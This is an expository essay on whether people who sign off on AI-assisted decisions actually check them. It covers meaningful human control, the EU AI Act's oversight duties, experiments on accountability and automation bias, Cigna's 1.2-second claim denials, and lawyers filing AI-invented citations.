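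**Information.** An officer who sees only a score and a recommendation can check little more than whether the form is complete. She also needs the applicant's documents, the main reasons for the recommendation and a list of the tool's known weaknesses. The order in which she sees them matters, because people who see a machine's score first tend to notice the evidence that fits it. Sterz and colleagues mention the option of showing reviewers the AI's answer only after they have made up their own minds. (Prompts that appear when a doctor and an AI disagree are a milder remedy.)

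**Competence.** If the officer has never assessed a seasonal worker's income, more time with the file will not help her much. Practice on outputs with deliberate errors can teach reviewers to recognise such errors later.

**Protection for refusing.** An officer who has everything else she needs may still approve a bad loan if refusing it would cost her a bonus. Sterz and colleagues suggest that even having to file a report after each override may lead reviewers to let a wrong output stand if they doubt they can explain their objection well. Protection need not cover an officer who refuses loans at random, but someone other than her sales manager should judge her reasons.

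### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, where it won wide support before anyone had worked out what it meant. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposes two tests, and a system must pass both.

A system passes the "tracking" test if it responds to the human reasons that matter in the situation, so that its behaviour would change if the relevant facts or reasons were different. One example of failure is an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but was detecting snow in the background. It gave good results on the usual photographs, but would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

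The "tracing" test requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand its capabilities and possible effects, and also to understand that others may justifiably hold him or her responsible for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that the commanders are responsible for its use, and commanders who accept the responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Neither group understands both things, so the test is not met and there is a responsibility gap.

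Suppose the lending tool recommends refusing a woman who earns most of her income in five summer months. She has attached a signed contract for next summer, which is a good reason to think she can repay. If the tool has only learned that people with irregular deposits often default, and would make the same recommendation without the contract, it is not responding to that reason. The loan officer can correct this, since the tracking test applies to the people and the software together. The bank responds to the right reason if the officer reads the contract and approves the loan, but not if she has two minutes and never opens the attachment, even though a human still makes the final decision.

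The arrangement may also fail the tracing test. The officer knows that the applicant will blame her, but she may believe that the tool took the contract into account. The supplier's engineers know that it did not, but regard lending decisions as the bank's responsibility. The bank could solve this by training the officer, or the head of lending could learn about the weakness and accept responsibility for using the tool anyway.

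Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that the person in control need not be the last one to handle the decision. The head of lending could therefore keep the bank's lending under meaningful human control, even though the officer who signs has almost none. That supports naming the senior manager as answerable, as UK law does, and not the officer. However, the tests do not measure whether the decisions are good. A bank that deliberately set the tool to make unaffordable loans could pass both, and its executives would plainly be to blame.

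Under the conditional view, people might escape blame by staying ignorant. Tracing responsibility back to earlier choices addresses this worry. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but is responsible for having chosen to drink. Likewise, an officer who skipped the training must answer for skipping it, and if the bank never offered any, responsibility passes to whoever decided not to offer it.

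### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act comes closest to writing these conditions into law. It covers "high-risk" systems, including those used for credit scoring, hiring and medicine. *Article 14* requires the provider, which develops the system, to make oversight possible. *Article 26* requires the deployer, which uses the system, to appoint the people who carry out that oversight.

| What the overseer needs | What the provider must do (Article 14) | What the deployer must do (Article 26) |
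|---|---|---|
| Authority | Let the overseer disregard, override or reverse an output, and halt the system with a "stop" button or something similar | Appoint people with the necessary authority |
| Time | Nothing specific | Nothing specific, though it must give "necessary support" |
| Information | Enable the overseer to understand the system's capacities and limits, monitor it and interpret its output | Use the system according to the instructions, monitor it and keep its logs for at least six months |
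| Competence | Enable the overseer to remain aware of automation bias | Appoint people with the necessary competence and training |
| Protection for refusing | Nothing specific | Nothing specific |

Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), believe that Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They point out that the explicit duty falls on the provider, although the deployer controls the workload and working conditions that help to cause the bias. Providers may also think that a warning in the manual is enough, but an officer who knows about automation bias may still have only two minutes for each file.

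Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the warning has to work, but a regulator would struggle to prove that it had failed. One wrong approval rarely shows that the reviewer was biased, and re-running the process as an experiment would be slow and expensive. They expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine the time stamps on decisions. Forty approvals nine seconds apart, for example, would suggest that the reviewer had not properly considered each case.

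The Act is strictest about remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in camera footage. At least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. If each of them misses one false match in five, and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only one in 25. The second check adds little, however, if the same resemblance fools both people. In law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, a false match can cause someone to lose their liberty, but the two-person rule does not apply there when it is considered disproportionate under EU or national law.

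Neither article makes the overseer personally liable. A self-employed doctor who uses a high-risk system has duties as its deployer, but a bank's loan officer does not, and whether anyone can sue, dismiss or discipline her depends on other laws. The articles also don't protect her if she refuses to approve a decision. The Act does require some of the means to check a decision, whereas the rules on an engineer's seal make the signer liable without ensuring that she has those means.

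Data protection law may affect the bank more directly, because it gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing. In its 2023 *SCHUFA* ruling, the EU's Court of Justice considered a lender that relied on an automated credit score. Laux and Ruschemeier read the ruling to mean that a decision can count as automated if the score was decisive, even if a person had real power to decide otherwise. A bank could therefore comply with Articles 14 and 26 and still be making automated decisions under data protection law.

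The Act's oversight duties will apply from December 2, 2027 to listed uses such as credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amending regulation of July 8, postponed the first date from August 2, 2026, citing delays in preparing technical standards. By October, the standards bodies had published only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, so firms still had none for human oversight. The amendments also softened firms' duty to ensure that staff understand AI well enough, and now require them to take measures to support staff learning.

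### Testing whether the conditions hold

A bank can slip files with known errors in among the real ones and count how many the officer catches. Pistillo and colleagues propose a similar test for AI companies, which would measure the share of planted flaws that get past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. To judge a named person, the bank would need that person's own score, since a combined score could look good because of the automated monitor even if the reviewer caught nothing. Small tests give imprecise results. If an officer catches 30 errors out of 50, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 73%. But the bank can also use planted errors to find out which condition is missing. If an officer catches 90% with no time limit and 40% on a normal day, she is competent but doesn't have enough time.

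Planted errors test only for the kinds of mistakes that somebody thought of. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies also re-examine random samples of AI-generated work. They would record what human review each item received, which defects were found, how serious they were and how long they took to find. A bank could ask a second officer to decide a random sample of approved loans again without seeing the first decision, much as US agencies may check payments by statistical sampling. If 1% of approvals are wrong, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one wrong approval.

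Records of overrides are easier to collect, and the law firm DLA Piper advises companies to analyse them for patterns of disagreement. A low override rate, like the agreement rates in Utah's pilots, proves little by itself. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* recommends looking at the quality of overrides and at whether reviewers could change the outcome. A bank could check how many refusals a colleague later reversed, and what happened to the pay of the officers who refused most often. It could also require written reasons for a random sample of approvals, not just for overrides, so that the extra work doesn't discourage officers from overriding.

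### Compliance on paper

The main objection to the conditional view is that real control costs so much that firms will produce documents instead. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) compare checklists with experiments that measure whether overseers catch errors. A checklist might include making the overseer aware of the tendency to trust AI too much, and a firm could tick that box after showing a ten-minute video. Experiments give better evidence, but they need specialist staff, their results may not carry over to other workplaces, and firms may have to repeat them when the system or the staff change. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant.

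IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that companies already tend to point to an organisational chart as evidence of human oversight. Testing is harder for AI agents that carry out long tasks by themselves. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing their outputs does not reliably catch their errors, and that most deployers cannot afford to test them comprehensively before deployment.

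Testing, however, costs the bank much less than reviewing every decision properly. Rechecking 300 loans at 12 minutes each takes 60 hours, whereas proper review of every decision requires five more salaries. The bank will therefore be tempted to pay for training and paperwork but economise on review time. Regulators could let a firm blame a signer only if it can produce test results showing that the signer was able to catch such errors. Otherwise, the firm, or the executive who set the workload, would be held responsible for the error. Signers would then have some reason to do badly on the tests, though a bank could move low scorers to other work.

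If proper review costs more than the AI saves, some firms will want to drop the review altogether. Under the conditional view, they may do so where the law allows it, as long as they also stop having a person sign for the decisions.

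## Does being held accountable make reviewers more careful?

The case for personal liability assumes that people check a machine's work more carefully when they have to answer for the result. Since the 1990s, psychologists have tested milder forms of accountability by telling some participants that they would have to justify their decisions, that they were responsible for them, or that mistakes would cost them money. Accountability made people more careful in some experiments, usually those where they could easily check the machine, but telling people that they were responsible did little by itself.

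### Pilots and students

The first experiments used flight simulators. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes one in which 80 students watched gauges and a map and pressed buttons to respond to events. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended what to press. These students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges were always right. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events, and students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aid also made six wrong recommendations, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them, although the correct reading was on the same screen.

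Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) then tested accountability as a remedy. According to Mosier, Fischer and Orasanu's *Addressing the Challenges in NextGen Decision Making* (2012), the experimenters made some students feel accountable for their speed, accuracy or overall performance, and did not make the others feel accountable. Students accountable for accuracy or overall performance checked the aid more often and made fewer omission and commission errors, without taking longer to respond. Mosier and colleagues report no such benefit for students accountable for speed. An employer who counts approvals is also holding reviewers accountable for speed.

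Among experienced airline pilots, by contrast, being held accountable had no significant effect on performance. The experimenters told one group that they would monitor how the pilots used the automation and then ask them to justify it in an interview. They told the other group that a computer had broken down, so there would be no performance data, and they switched off the monitors and pointed the video camera away.

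However, pilots who said afterwards that they had felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer omission errors, whichever group they were in. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996) had reported a similar pattern in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*. This correlation is weaker evidence than a difference between the groups would have been, because conscientious pilots may both feel accountable and check their instruments. Pilots who have just checked everything may also be more likely to say they felt accountable.

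Mosier and colleagues conclude that imposing accountability on pilots is not enough, and that they have to internalise it. This is a problem for defenders of personal liability, because a law can only impose accountability. But every pilot in the study already answered to an airline and a regulator, and being told that a computer was broken is unlikely to have made them forget that, so the experiment tested whether a little more accountability helps people who already have a lot.

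Two later experiments again tested people with less at stake. Shah and Bliss (2017), in *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, gave 52 students a simulated combat task in which an automated aid helped to identify targets. Students whose aid was right 60% of the time made more mistakes than those whose aid was right 80% of the time, but holding students accountable removed the difference. The result needs repeating because the 52 students were spread over four conditions.

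In these studies an experimenter was usually nearby, unlike a signer's regulator. Wilkins (2019) therefore left out the authority figure in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*. He told half of his 40 participants that someone would interview them after a computer game, and the other half that nobody was collecting data. Those who expected an interview shared more resources with their AI partner, so expecting questions changed behaviour even with nobody watching. But the game measured cooperation, not whether people catch a machine's errors.

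### Telling reviewers that they are responsible

The mildest way to make people accountable is to tell them that the decision is theirs, as many employers' AI policies do. In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) had participants select job applicants with the help of an AI dashboard. Some read only general information about the system, some read that it could make errors, and some read that they were responsible for the decision. The warning about errors led people to check more, but the reminder of responsibility did not, which Kupfer and colleagues had not expected. The warning may have been more effective because people learned from it what to look for, whereas the reminder only gave them a reason to check. Participants who checked more also chose more suitable applicants.

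Liu and Wu (2026) studied a situation closer to that of a real signer in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*. They recruited 105 licensed hospital doctors through a Chinese online platform and analysed the results of 96, excluding nine who failed attention checks. Each doctor diagnosed ten written cases adapted from China's medical licensing examination. After each diagnosis, the doctor saw the answer and reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 model and could revise the diagnosis if the two disagreed.

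Liu and Wu randomly assigned the doctors to four groups of 24. One group read that doctors bore full responsibility for the diagnosis, and another read that doctors shared it equally with the AI's developers. A third had what Liu and Wu call "dynamic" responsibility, with reminders when the doctor and the AI disagreed. The fourth, a control group, had none of these.

| Group | Correct final diagnoses | Difference from control, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) | Gap between confidence and accuracy (0 is best) |
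|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 59.2% | – | 0.150 |
| Full responsibility | 59.6% | +0.4 (−8.9 to +9.8) | 0.193 |
| Equal responsibility | 49.6% | −9.6 (−19.9 to +0.7) | 0.383 |
| Reminders at disagreement | 71.7% | +12.5 (+4.3 to +20.7) | 0.040 |

The experiment is too weak to support Liu and Wu's view that the result for full responsibility is evidence against the "captain of the ship" doctrine, under which the doctor in charge answers for everything. The interval runs from a loss of almost nine percentage points to a gain of almost ten, and a gain that large would matter a great deal in a hospital. The doctors read a statement about responsibility, but there was no patient, and nobody could sue them or report them to a licensing board. The control group also consisted of licensed doctors, who may feel responsible for a diagnosis whether or not they read such a statement.

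The result for reminders is more promising. It amounts to about 30 more correct diagnoses out of 240, which chance alone would rarely produce. But large effects found in small experiments are often overestimates, and it is not clear why the reminders helped. Doctors who received them agreed with the AI more and changed their diagnoses more often, so they may have gained by following accurate advice rather than by checking it better. Liu and Wu do not report how often GPT-5.2 was right. If following the AI was what helped, it is hard to explain why doctors with equal responsibility, who also changed their minds more often, had the lowest accuracy of all.

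If the effect is real, a hospital could produce it by redesigning a screen, without changing anyone's liability. Liu and Wu warn that doctors may stop noticing the reminders over time, as they do with other alerts, and ten cases are too few to tell whether they do.

### When the AI is an "employee"

People may also check less when they feel that someone else is responsible. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) asked 813 managers in finance and human resources to find planted errors in up to five documents in 20 minutes. Managers in the same field reviewed the same documents but read different accounts of who had written them. Some read that they had used an AI tool, some that the author was ALEX-3, an AI employee who reported to them, and some that the author was Alex, a human employee.

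On average, the label made no significant difference, but it did matter among managers whose firms already listed AI agents on their organisational charts. When these managers believed that an AI employee, rather than an AI tool, had written the documents, they scored 16% lower at finding errors without raising false alarms. They also assigned about nine percentage points less of the accountability to themselves and about eight points more to the AI. In a preliminary survey, 23% of managers said their firms listed AI agents on their organisational charts.

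They were also about 22 percentage points more likely to ask for a second review, from a base of 50%. The experimenters rewarded managers for asking when they had found fewer than half of the errors, and penalised them for asking when they had found most of them. These managers were catching fewer errors, so some of the extra requests were sensible. But when a second review cost nothing, 98% of managers who had worked with the AI tool asked for one, which suggests that signers will usually pass a file on if doing so is free, whether or not the next person reads it.

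The finding rests on a minority of the sample. If 23% of the 813 participants came from such firms, there were only about 60 of them per label. The public part of the trial's registration (Bedard et al., 2026, *AI Framing and Review Behavior*) does not mention this comparison, although the full analysis plan is not public. Wiles and colleagues looked for the same pattern by firm size, industry and managers' use of AI, and did not find it. BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) reports that managers found 18% fewer errors but does not mention that the finding is limited to one subgroup.

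The experiment varied a label, not anyone's accountability, so it cannot prove that the managers checked less because they felt less responsible. Interviews make that explanation plausible, though. One manager told Wiles and colleagues that when the AI makes a mistake, "it's not on you as a human, it's on the technology." Krass mentions a firm in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?* that named its agent Kevin, and when there is an error, people there ask why Kevin made it.

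### Small bets on the right answer

Other experiments tested financial incentives instead of responsibility. Shaw and Nave's *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026) reports the most encouraging results for defenders of liability. They gave 450 people reasoning puzzles and an optional AI chatbot, which they had secretly set up to answer some puzzles wrongly. One group earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether each answer was right. The other group had neither the incentives nor the feedback.

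When the chatbot was wrong, people with incentives and feedback rejected its advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for people without them. They also followed correct advice slightly more often (92.2% compared with 87.6%), so they were better at telling good advice from bad, not just more suspicious. They still accepted more than half of the wrong advice, which Shaw and Nave call "cognitive surrender".

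Wharton Executive Education (2026) presents this as an optimistic finding for organisations, but few employers could reproduce it. Shaw and Nave did not test the money and the feedback separately, and the feedback may explain most of the effect, because it showed people straight away that the chatbot made mistakes. A loan officer may wait a year to learn that a borrower could not repay. In another of their experiments, a 30-second limit lowered the accuracy of people who relied on the chatbot from 20.4% to 12.1% when its advice was wrong. A tight quota could therefore undo some of what an incentive achieves.

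A careful signer must also be willing to say she doesn't know. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested this willingness in five experiments with 3,132 people, reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. They asked participants about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, because the AI they used almost always got these wrong. Participants could decline to answer any question.

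In the last three experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and neither gained nor lost by declining, so answering made sense only if they thought they were more likely to be right than wrong. The table shows how often people declined.

| Experiment | No AI, no money at stake | No AI, money at stake | AI, no money at stake | AI, money at stake |
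|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stakes explained once (812 people) | 17% | 21% | 1% | 2% |
| Reminder before every question (843 people) | 32% | 41% | 2% | 8% |
| Reminder, and AI advice appears unasked (853 people) | 35% | 39% | 1% | 7% |

Declining to answer is the closest thing in any of these experiments to refusing to sign. In the second experiment in the table, having money at stake raised the refusal rate by six percentage points among people with AI. But among people with money at stake, access to AI lowered that rate by 33 points. Money also led people with AI to consult it less often, on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and to get 16% right instead of 11%. They still answered about three-quarters of the questions wrong, even though declining would have cost them nothing.

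Film trivia is a poor substitute for a medical file, and participants did not know that Marcoccia and colleagues had chosen questions the AI would get wrong. But the experiment was easier than a signer's job in one way, because participants did not have to explain to an employer why they had declined.

Penalties can also fail to improve how people use AI advice. Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, asked 302 online workers to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine. The workers decided, saw an AI's verdict, which was wrong half the time, and decided again. They earned 50 cents for each correct answer throughout, and in one of three rounds they also lost 80 cents for each wrong one. The threat of a loss did not make them use the advice better, although Haduong and Smith had expected it to. In two of the three versions of the task,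 workers facing a loss were slightly more likely to abandon a correct judgement when the AI's verdict differed, though this may be due to chance.

People can tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones only about 55% of the time, so these workers had almost nothing to check the AI against. Worrying more about mistakes could not make them more accurate. The penalty was also weaker than it appeared, because Haduong and Smith guaranteed everyone a wage of $20 an hour.

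Pressure can also make people too wary of AI. Haduong and Smith cite a 2023 survey of business managers by Gazit and colleagues, which found that the pressure of responsibility overrode logical reasoning and led managers to make worse use of AI advice. The survey asked managers how they would behave and did not observe them at work.

### Process and outcome accountability

Some of these differences may come from what people have to answer for. Under outcome accountability, a loan officer answers for whether the borrower repaid. Under process accountability, she has to justify how she decided, for example by saying which documents she read and why she agreed with the AI. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed decades of experiments in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999) and concluded that process accountability is more likely to improve people's judgement.

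Careful thought can improve a process, but the outcome also depends on luck and on facts nobody could have known. Someone judged only by results may become anxious without knowing what to do differently, or may stick with an earlier decision, hoping it will work out.

Their review, which Wilkins summarises, also found that accountability works best when people know before they decide that they will have to justify themselves, and when they do not know what their audience wants to hear. People who learn afterwards that they must justify a decision tend to defend what they have already done. People who know their audience's opinion can agree with it instead of thinking for themselves. Tetlock and others have also found that accountable people sometimes give weight to irrelevant information, so more thought does not guarantee a better decision.

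Outcome accountability is especially weak when a machine is usually right. Suppose an AI makes one mistake in every 500 decisions and a reviewer handles 20 a day. If she approves everything without reading it, she will approve a mistake about once every 25 working days. On the other days, her results will look as good as those of a colleague who checks every file. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (2026) similarly finds, using a formal model, that when institutions judge workers by outcomes, some workers rationally delegate too much and check too little, even without any bias. In the model, a tiny difference in how well two people can check may lead them to work in completely different ways.

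The UK's reasonable-steps test is a form of process accountability, and so is the rule under which Missouri could have disciplined the Hyatt engineers even if the walkways had never fallen. But regulators and courts usually examine the process because the outcome was bad, so a signer who expects questions only after a disaster can still gamble that none will happen.

Process accountability has its own weakness with AI, because following the system may be the easiest decision to justify. A doctor who overrides a well-tested tool and is wrong has more to explain than one who follows it and is wrong. She may also know that the hospital she answers to wants her to trust the tool. People's accounts of how they decided can be unreliable too. In the cockpit study, pilots remembered seeing signals that they expected but that had never appeared.

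### Why the results differ

Checking was easy in some of these experiments and almost impossible in others.

| Participants | What they faced | What they could check the machine against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students in a flight simulator (Mosier and colleagues) | Answering for accuracy or overall performance | Other instruments | Fewer errors, more checking |
| Airline pilots (Mosier and colleagues) | Monitoring and an interview | Other instruments | No significant change |
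| People selecting applicants (Kupfer and colleagues) | A statement of responsibility | Applicants' details | No increase in checking |
| Doctors (Liu and Wu) | A statement of full responsibility | The case notes and their training | No significant change |
| People solving puzzles (Shaw and Nave) | 20 cents an answer, with feedback | Their own reasoning | Rejected wrong advice twice as often |
| People answering film questions (Marcoccia and colleagues) | 10 cents an answer | Their memory of the film | Slightly more refusals and correct answers |
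| People judging hotel reviews (Haduong and Smith) | 80 cents lost for each error | Almost nothing | No improvement |

Accountability seems to produce a large improvement only when reviewers have something to check against, but that is not enough, since the pilots and doctors had it too. Unlike the students, they were already licensed professionals. If years of training and liability had already made them careful, a further reminder could add little. The experiments with professionals therefore measure the effect of adding accountability, and provide almost no evidence about the effect of removing it, as has happened for doctors named on Utah's AI prescriptions.

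Timing may explain more. Signers satisfy one of Lerner and Tetlock's conditions, because they know about their liability before they decide. But they may not be thinking about it late in the day with 60 files left. Marcoccia and colleagues found a clear effect of money on refusals when they reminded people of it before every question, and none when they mentioned it only at the start. They also stopped asking people how confident they were, which may have contributed. Liu and Wu's reminders appeared when the doctor had a specific reason to think again. An employment contract that mentions responsibility once is more like the arrangements that had little effect.

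However, those reminders appear only when the reviewer and the AI disagree, so they cannot help if both make the same mistake. They also work only if the reviewer forms an opinion before seeing the AI's answer, which the doctors did but many signers do not.

The audience is the hardest of these conditions to reproduce in a laboratory. Participants usually answered to a researcher who wanted accurate decisions. A reviewer at work answers to a manager who sees the queue every day and a regulator who may never ask about her files. If the manager wants fast approvals, the reviewer is accountable for speed now and for accuracy perhaps years later. None of these experiments put those two demands in conflict.

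### Rare errors and real careers

The largest penalty in these experiments was 80 cents, so it is unclear how people would respond if a mistake could end their career. They might check much more thoroughly, but they might also reject good advice to be safe, refuse to use the system, or put their effort into records that would protect them later.

The experiments were also short. Wiles and colleagues gave their managers 20 minutes, and Haduong and Smith's task took about half an hour. Wilkins notes that nobody knows how long the effects of accountability last. Most of the machines were wrong far more often than a firm would tolerate, which gave participants reason to stay alert. In practice, a signer may see only correct recommendations for weeks, and her fear of liability may fade as she stops expecting mistakes. The small penalties in the experiments may understate the effect of liability,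 but the short sessions and frequent errors probably overstate it.

One trial under way should at least show which part of accountability matters. Dharanikota and Ilango (2026), in *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, plan two experiments, each with about 400 people who will forecast product demand with an AI's help. The first compares people who are responsible for the AI's errors with people who can leave them to a team of analysts. The second separates taking the blame from having one's performance monitored and from being able to challenge the AI. The trial runs until December 2027, and it too uses online participants.

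A bank or hospital could test the effect of accountability in conditions closer to a signer's daily work, without threatening anyone's career. It could randomly choose which reviewers must explain a few of their approvals each week, then compare how many planted errors each group caught over six months. If one in 500 decisions contained a planted error, a reviewer who handles 20 decisions a day would see only about five errors in that time. The employer would need a hundred or more reviewers to learn much, which may be one reason researchers prefer to work with an AI that is often wrong.

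## Do the people who sign check what they sign?

Participants in the experiments on accountability had little to lose, so the results cannot show how people behave when signing is part of their job and they could lose their licence or career. Records from insurers, courts and banks show that some of these people sign without reading, even when a check would take only minutes. Experts who try to check a machine's work catch most of its mistakes in some tasks and few in others.

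### 300,000 denials in 100 hours

In March 2023, ProPublica described how doctors at Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, refused to pay for tests and treatments. Software checked the diagnosis on each claim against a list of those for which Cigna considered the procedure necessary. If the diagnosis was not on the list, the claim went to one of the company's medical directors, who signed the denial. According to internal records, these doctors denied over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

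Cigna's doctors denied about 300,000 claims in two months, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. The total is 100 hours, or two and a half weeks of full-time work for one doctor. At five minutes a claim, the same denials would have taken 25,000 hours and occupied about 70 doctors full-time for the two months. One medical director denied 121,000 claims, which would take about 40 hours at the average speed. "We literally click and submit," a former Cigna doctor told ProPublica, adding that 50 claims took ten seconds.

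Former employees said that the doctors never saw the patients' records, so they had nothing to check the software against. Cigna also sent the doctors a monthly scorecard of how many cases they had cleared.

Nobody read the files because a proper review could cost more than refusing the claim saved. Having a nurse screen a claim and a doctor review it before refusing it could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna had previously found it cheaper to pay many small claims. In 2014, it considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. It expected to refuse 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 a claim. If each refusal had needed a review costing more than that, it would have been cheaper to keep paying the claims. A rule requiring a doctor's decision could therefore have limited what Cigna delegated to the software, but only if the doctor had to review each claim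 rather than just click to approve the refusal.

### Cigna's reply and the lawsuit

Cigna says the process covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures and automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks, and that the denials are less than 1% of all Cigna's claims. It says the software only matches codes and involves no AI. It also says that patients have already had the treatment, that most pay nothing extra, and that medical directors review the mismatches. In court, Cigna called the article "misleading and inflammatory" (Hilton, 2025, *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*).

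These figures do not contradict the 1.2 seconds, since 1% of a large insurer's claims can easily be 300,000. Cigna's better point is that matching codes takes no medical judgement. RACmonitor's *ProPublica Report on Bulk Medical Claim Denials Misses the Mark* notes that Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, has similar rules on which diagnoses justify which tests. But if the task takes no medical judgement, a doctor does not need to sign the result. In ProPublica's main example, a medical director signed a letter telling the patient that his vitamin D test was not "medically necessary". An independent reviewer who read the patient's records disagreed, and Cigna paid.

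Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. The company argued that its doctors made the decisions, as its insurance plans promised, because they used the software. Judge Dale Drozd of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected this argument in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). He held that letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" conflicted with the plain language of the plans. He also found that the patients had adequately alleged a breach of a California law under which only a licensed professional may refuse care as medically unnecessary. He noted the allegation that the doctors spent 1.2 seconds on each claim and so could not even oversee the algorithm.

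At that stage the judge had to assume that the patients' allegations were true, so he did not find that Cigna had done what they described. He also dismissed several of the legal claims, partly because Cigna showed that three of the patients had not had their insurance claims denied through this process. Two named plaintiffs remained by August 2026, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The parties proposed a schedule that gives them until March 2027 to argue whether the two can represent other patients, and an earlier order set the trial for November 30, 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

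The defendants in the California case are Cigna companies, not the doctors who signed, so a doctor who signs a batch without checking it still has little reason to expect a personal penalty.

### Lawyers and invented citations

Lawyers are a better test of personal liability, because judges do punish them individually and the error is easy to find. A case that an AI tool made up won't appear in the legal databases, and checking takes a minute or two. The risk is also well known. In June 2023, a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief containing cases that ChatGPT had invented, and newspapers around the world covered it.

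Lawyers have kept filing such briefs. The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on made-up material (Charlotin, in *AI Hallucination Cases*). At the end of May 2025 it held 129 cases, over 30 of them added that month, according to The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content*. TinyApps' *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026) recorded the total in early June 2026, and Vaquill, a legal software vendor, gives the latest total, which includes 1,492 cases in the United States.

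| Date | Cases in the database | New cases a day since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| End of May 2025 | 129 | – |
| Late April 2026 | 1,352 | About 4 |
| June 4, 2026 | 1,545 | About 5 |
| October 10, 2026 | 2,184 | About 5 |

The number of new cases a day rose from about one in May 2025 to about five by the following spring, then levelled off. Charlotin adds older decisions as he finds them, so the dates are only a rough guide to when people filed the documents.

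Most fines are small compared with a lawyer's income. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a case in which the judge wrote that ignorance of AI's risks was no longer an excuse, fined the lawyer $1,000 and ordered a three-hour course. The highest fine in the United States up to October 2025 was $31,100, according to Burton's *AI Hallucinations Dominate as the Key Challenge in Legal Cases*. Judges can also order a lawyer to tell clients about the misconduct, as the judge in the Eleventh Circuit case did. Charlotin told AFP that such lawyers' credibility is "in tatters", but that some still win because they were right on the merits.

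A lawyer who thinks only of fines may decide that checking is not worth it. Suppose checking a brief takes an hour worth $300, one brief in 50 contains an invented case, and the other side or the judge notices half of these. Each unchecked brief then carries a 1% risk of being caught, and the fine would have to exceed $30,000 for checking to save money. The damage to the lawyer's reputation may cost far more than that, but a busy lawyer can easily ignore it.

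Some lawyers may also think that using a specialist legal research tool, which looks up real documents before answering, counts as checking. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites research by Magesh and colleagues which found that these tools still hallucinate at rates of 17% to 33%. At least one state has changed its court rules to require lawyers to verify in their filings that the authorities they cite exist. Lawyers already had that duty, but a required statement with each filing could remind them of it at the right moment.

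### What the count leaves out

We can't tell from the 2,184 cases how often lawyers fail to check, because nobody knows how many filings they prepared with AI. American state courts alone receive about 15 million civil cases a year (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026, *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*). Even if all 1,492 US cases had arisen in a single year, that would be about one for every 10,000 civil cases in state courts. Many of those civil cases involve no legal research, so the rate among briefs must be higher, but it could still be low.

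The count also leaves out every invented case that no judge noticed. It overstates how many lawyers are involved, because it includes people who represent themselves and have no licence to lose.

The trend also can't show whether sanctions work. If lawyers' use of AI grew tenfold while bad filings grew fivefold, an AI-assisted filing would be less likely to be bad than before. There might have been many more bad filings without the threat of sanctions. The database does show that some professionals will skip a quick check that they know how to do, even when they are personally liable for skipping it. A clearer duty to check would probably not have helped much in those cases.

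### Signing without reading before AI

Employees of mortgage companies were signing documents they hadn't read long before AI was involved. To repossess a home in many US states, a lender needs an affidavit from someone who swears to have personal knowledge of the debt. After the housing crash of 2007–2008, lenders needed huge numbers of these affidavits. An employee of GMAC Mortgage testified that he signed about 10,000 documents a month, or roughly one every working minute, and that he had not checked what he was swearing to. The press called this "robo-signing".

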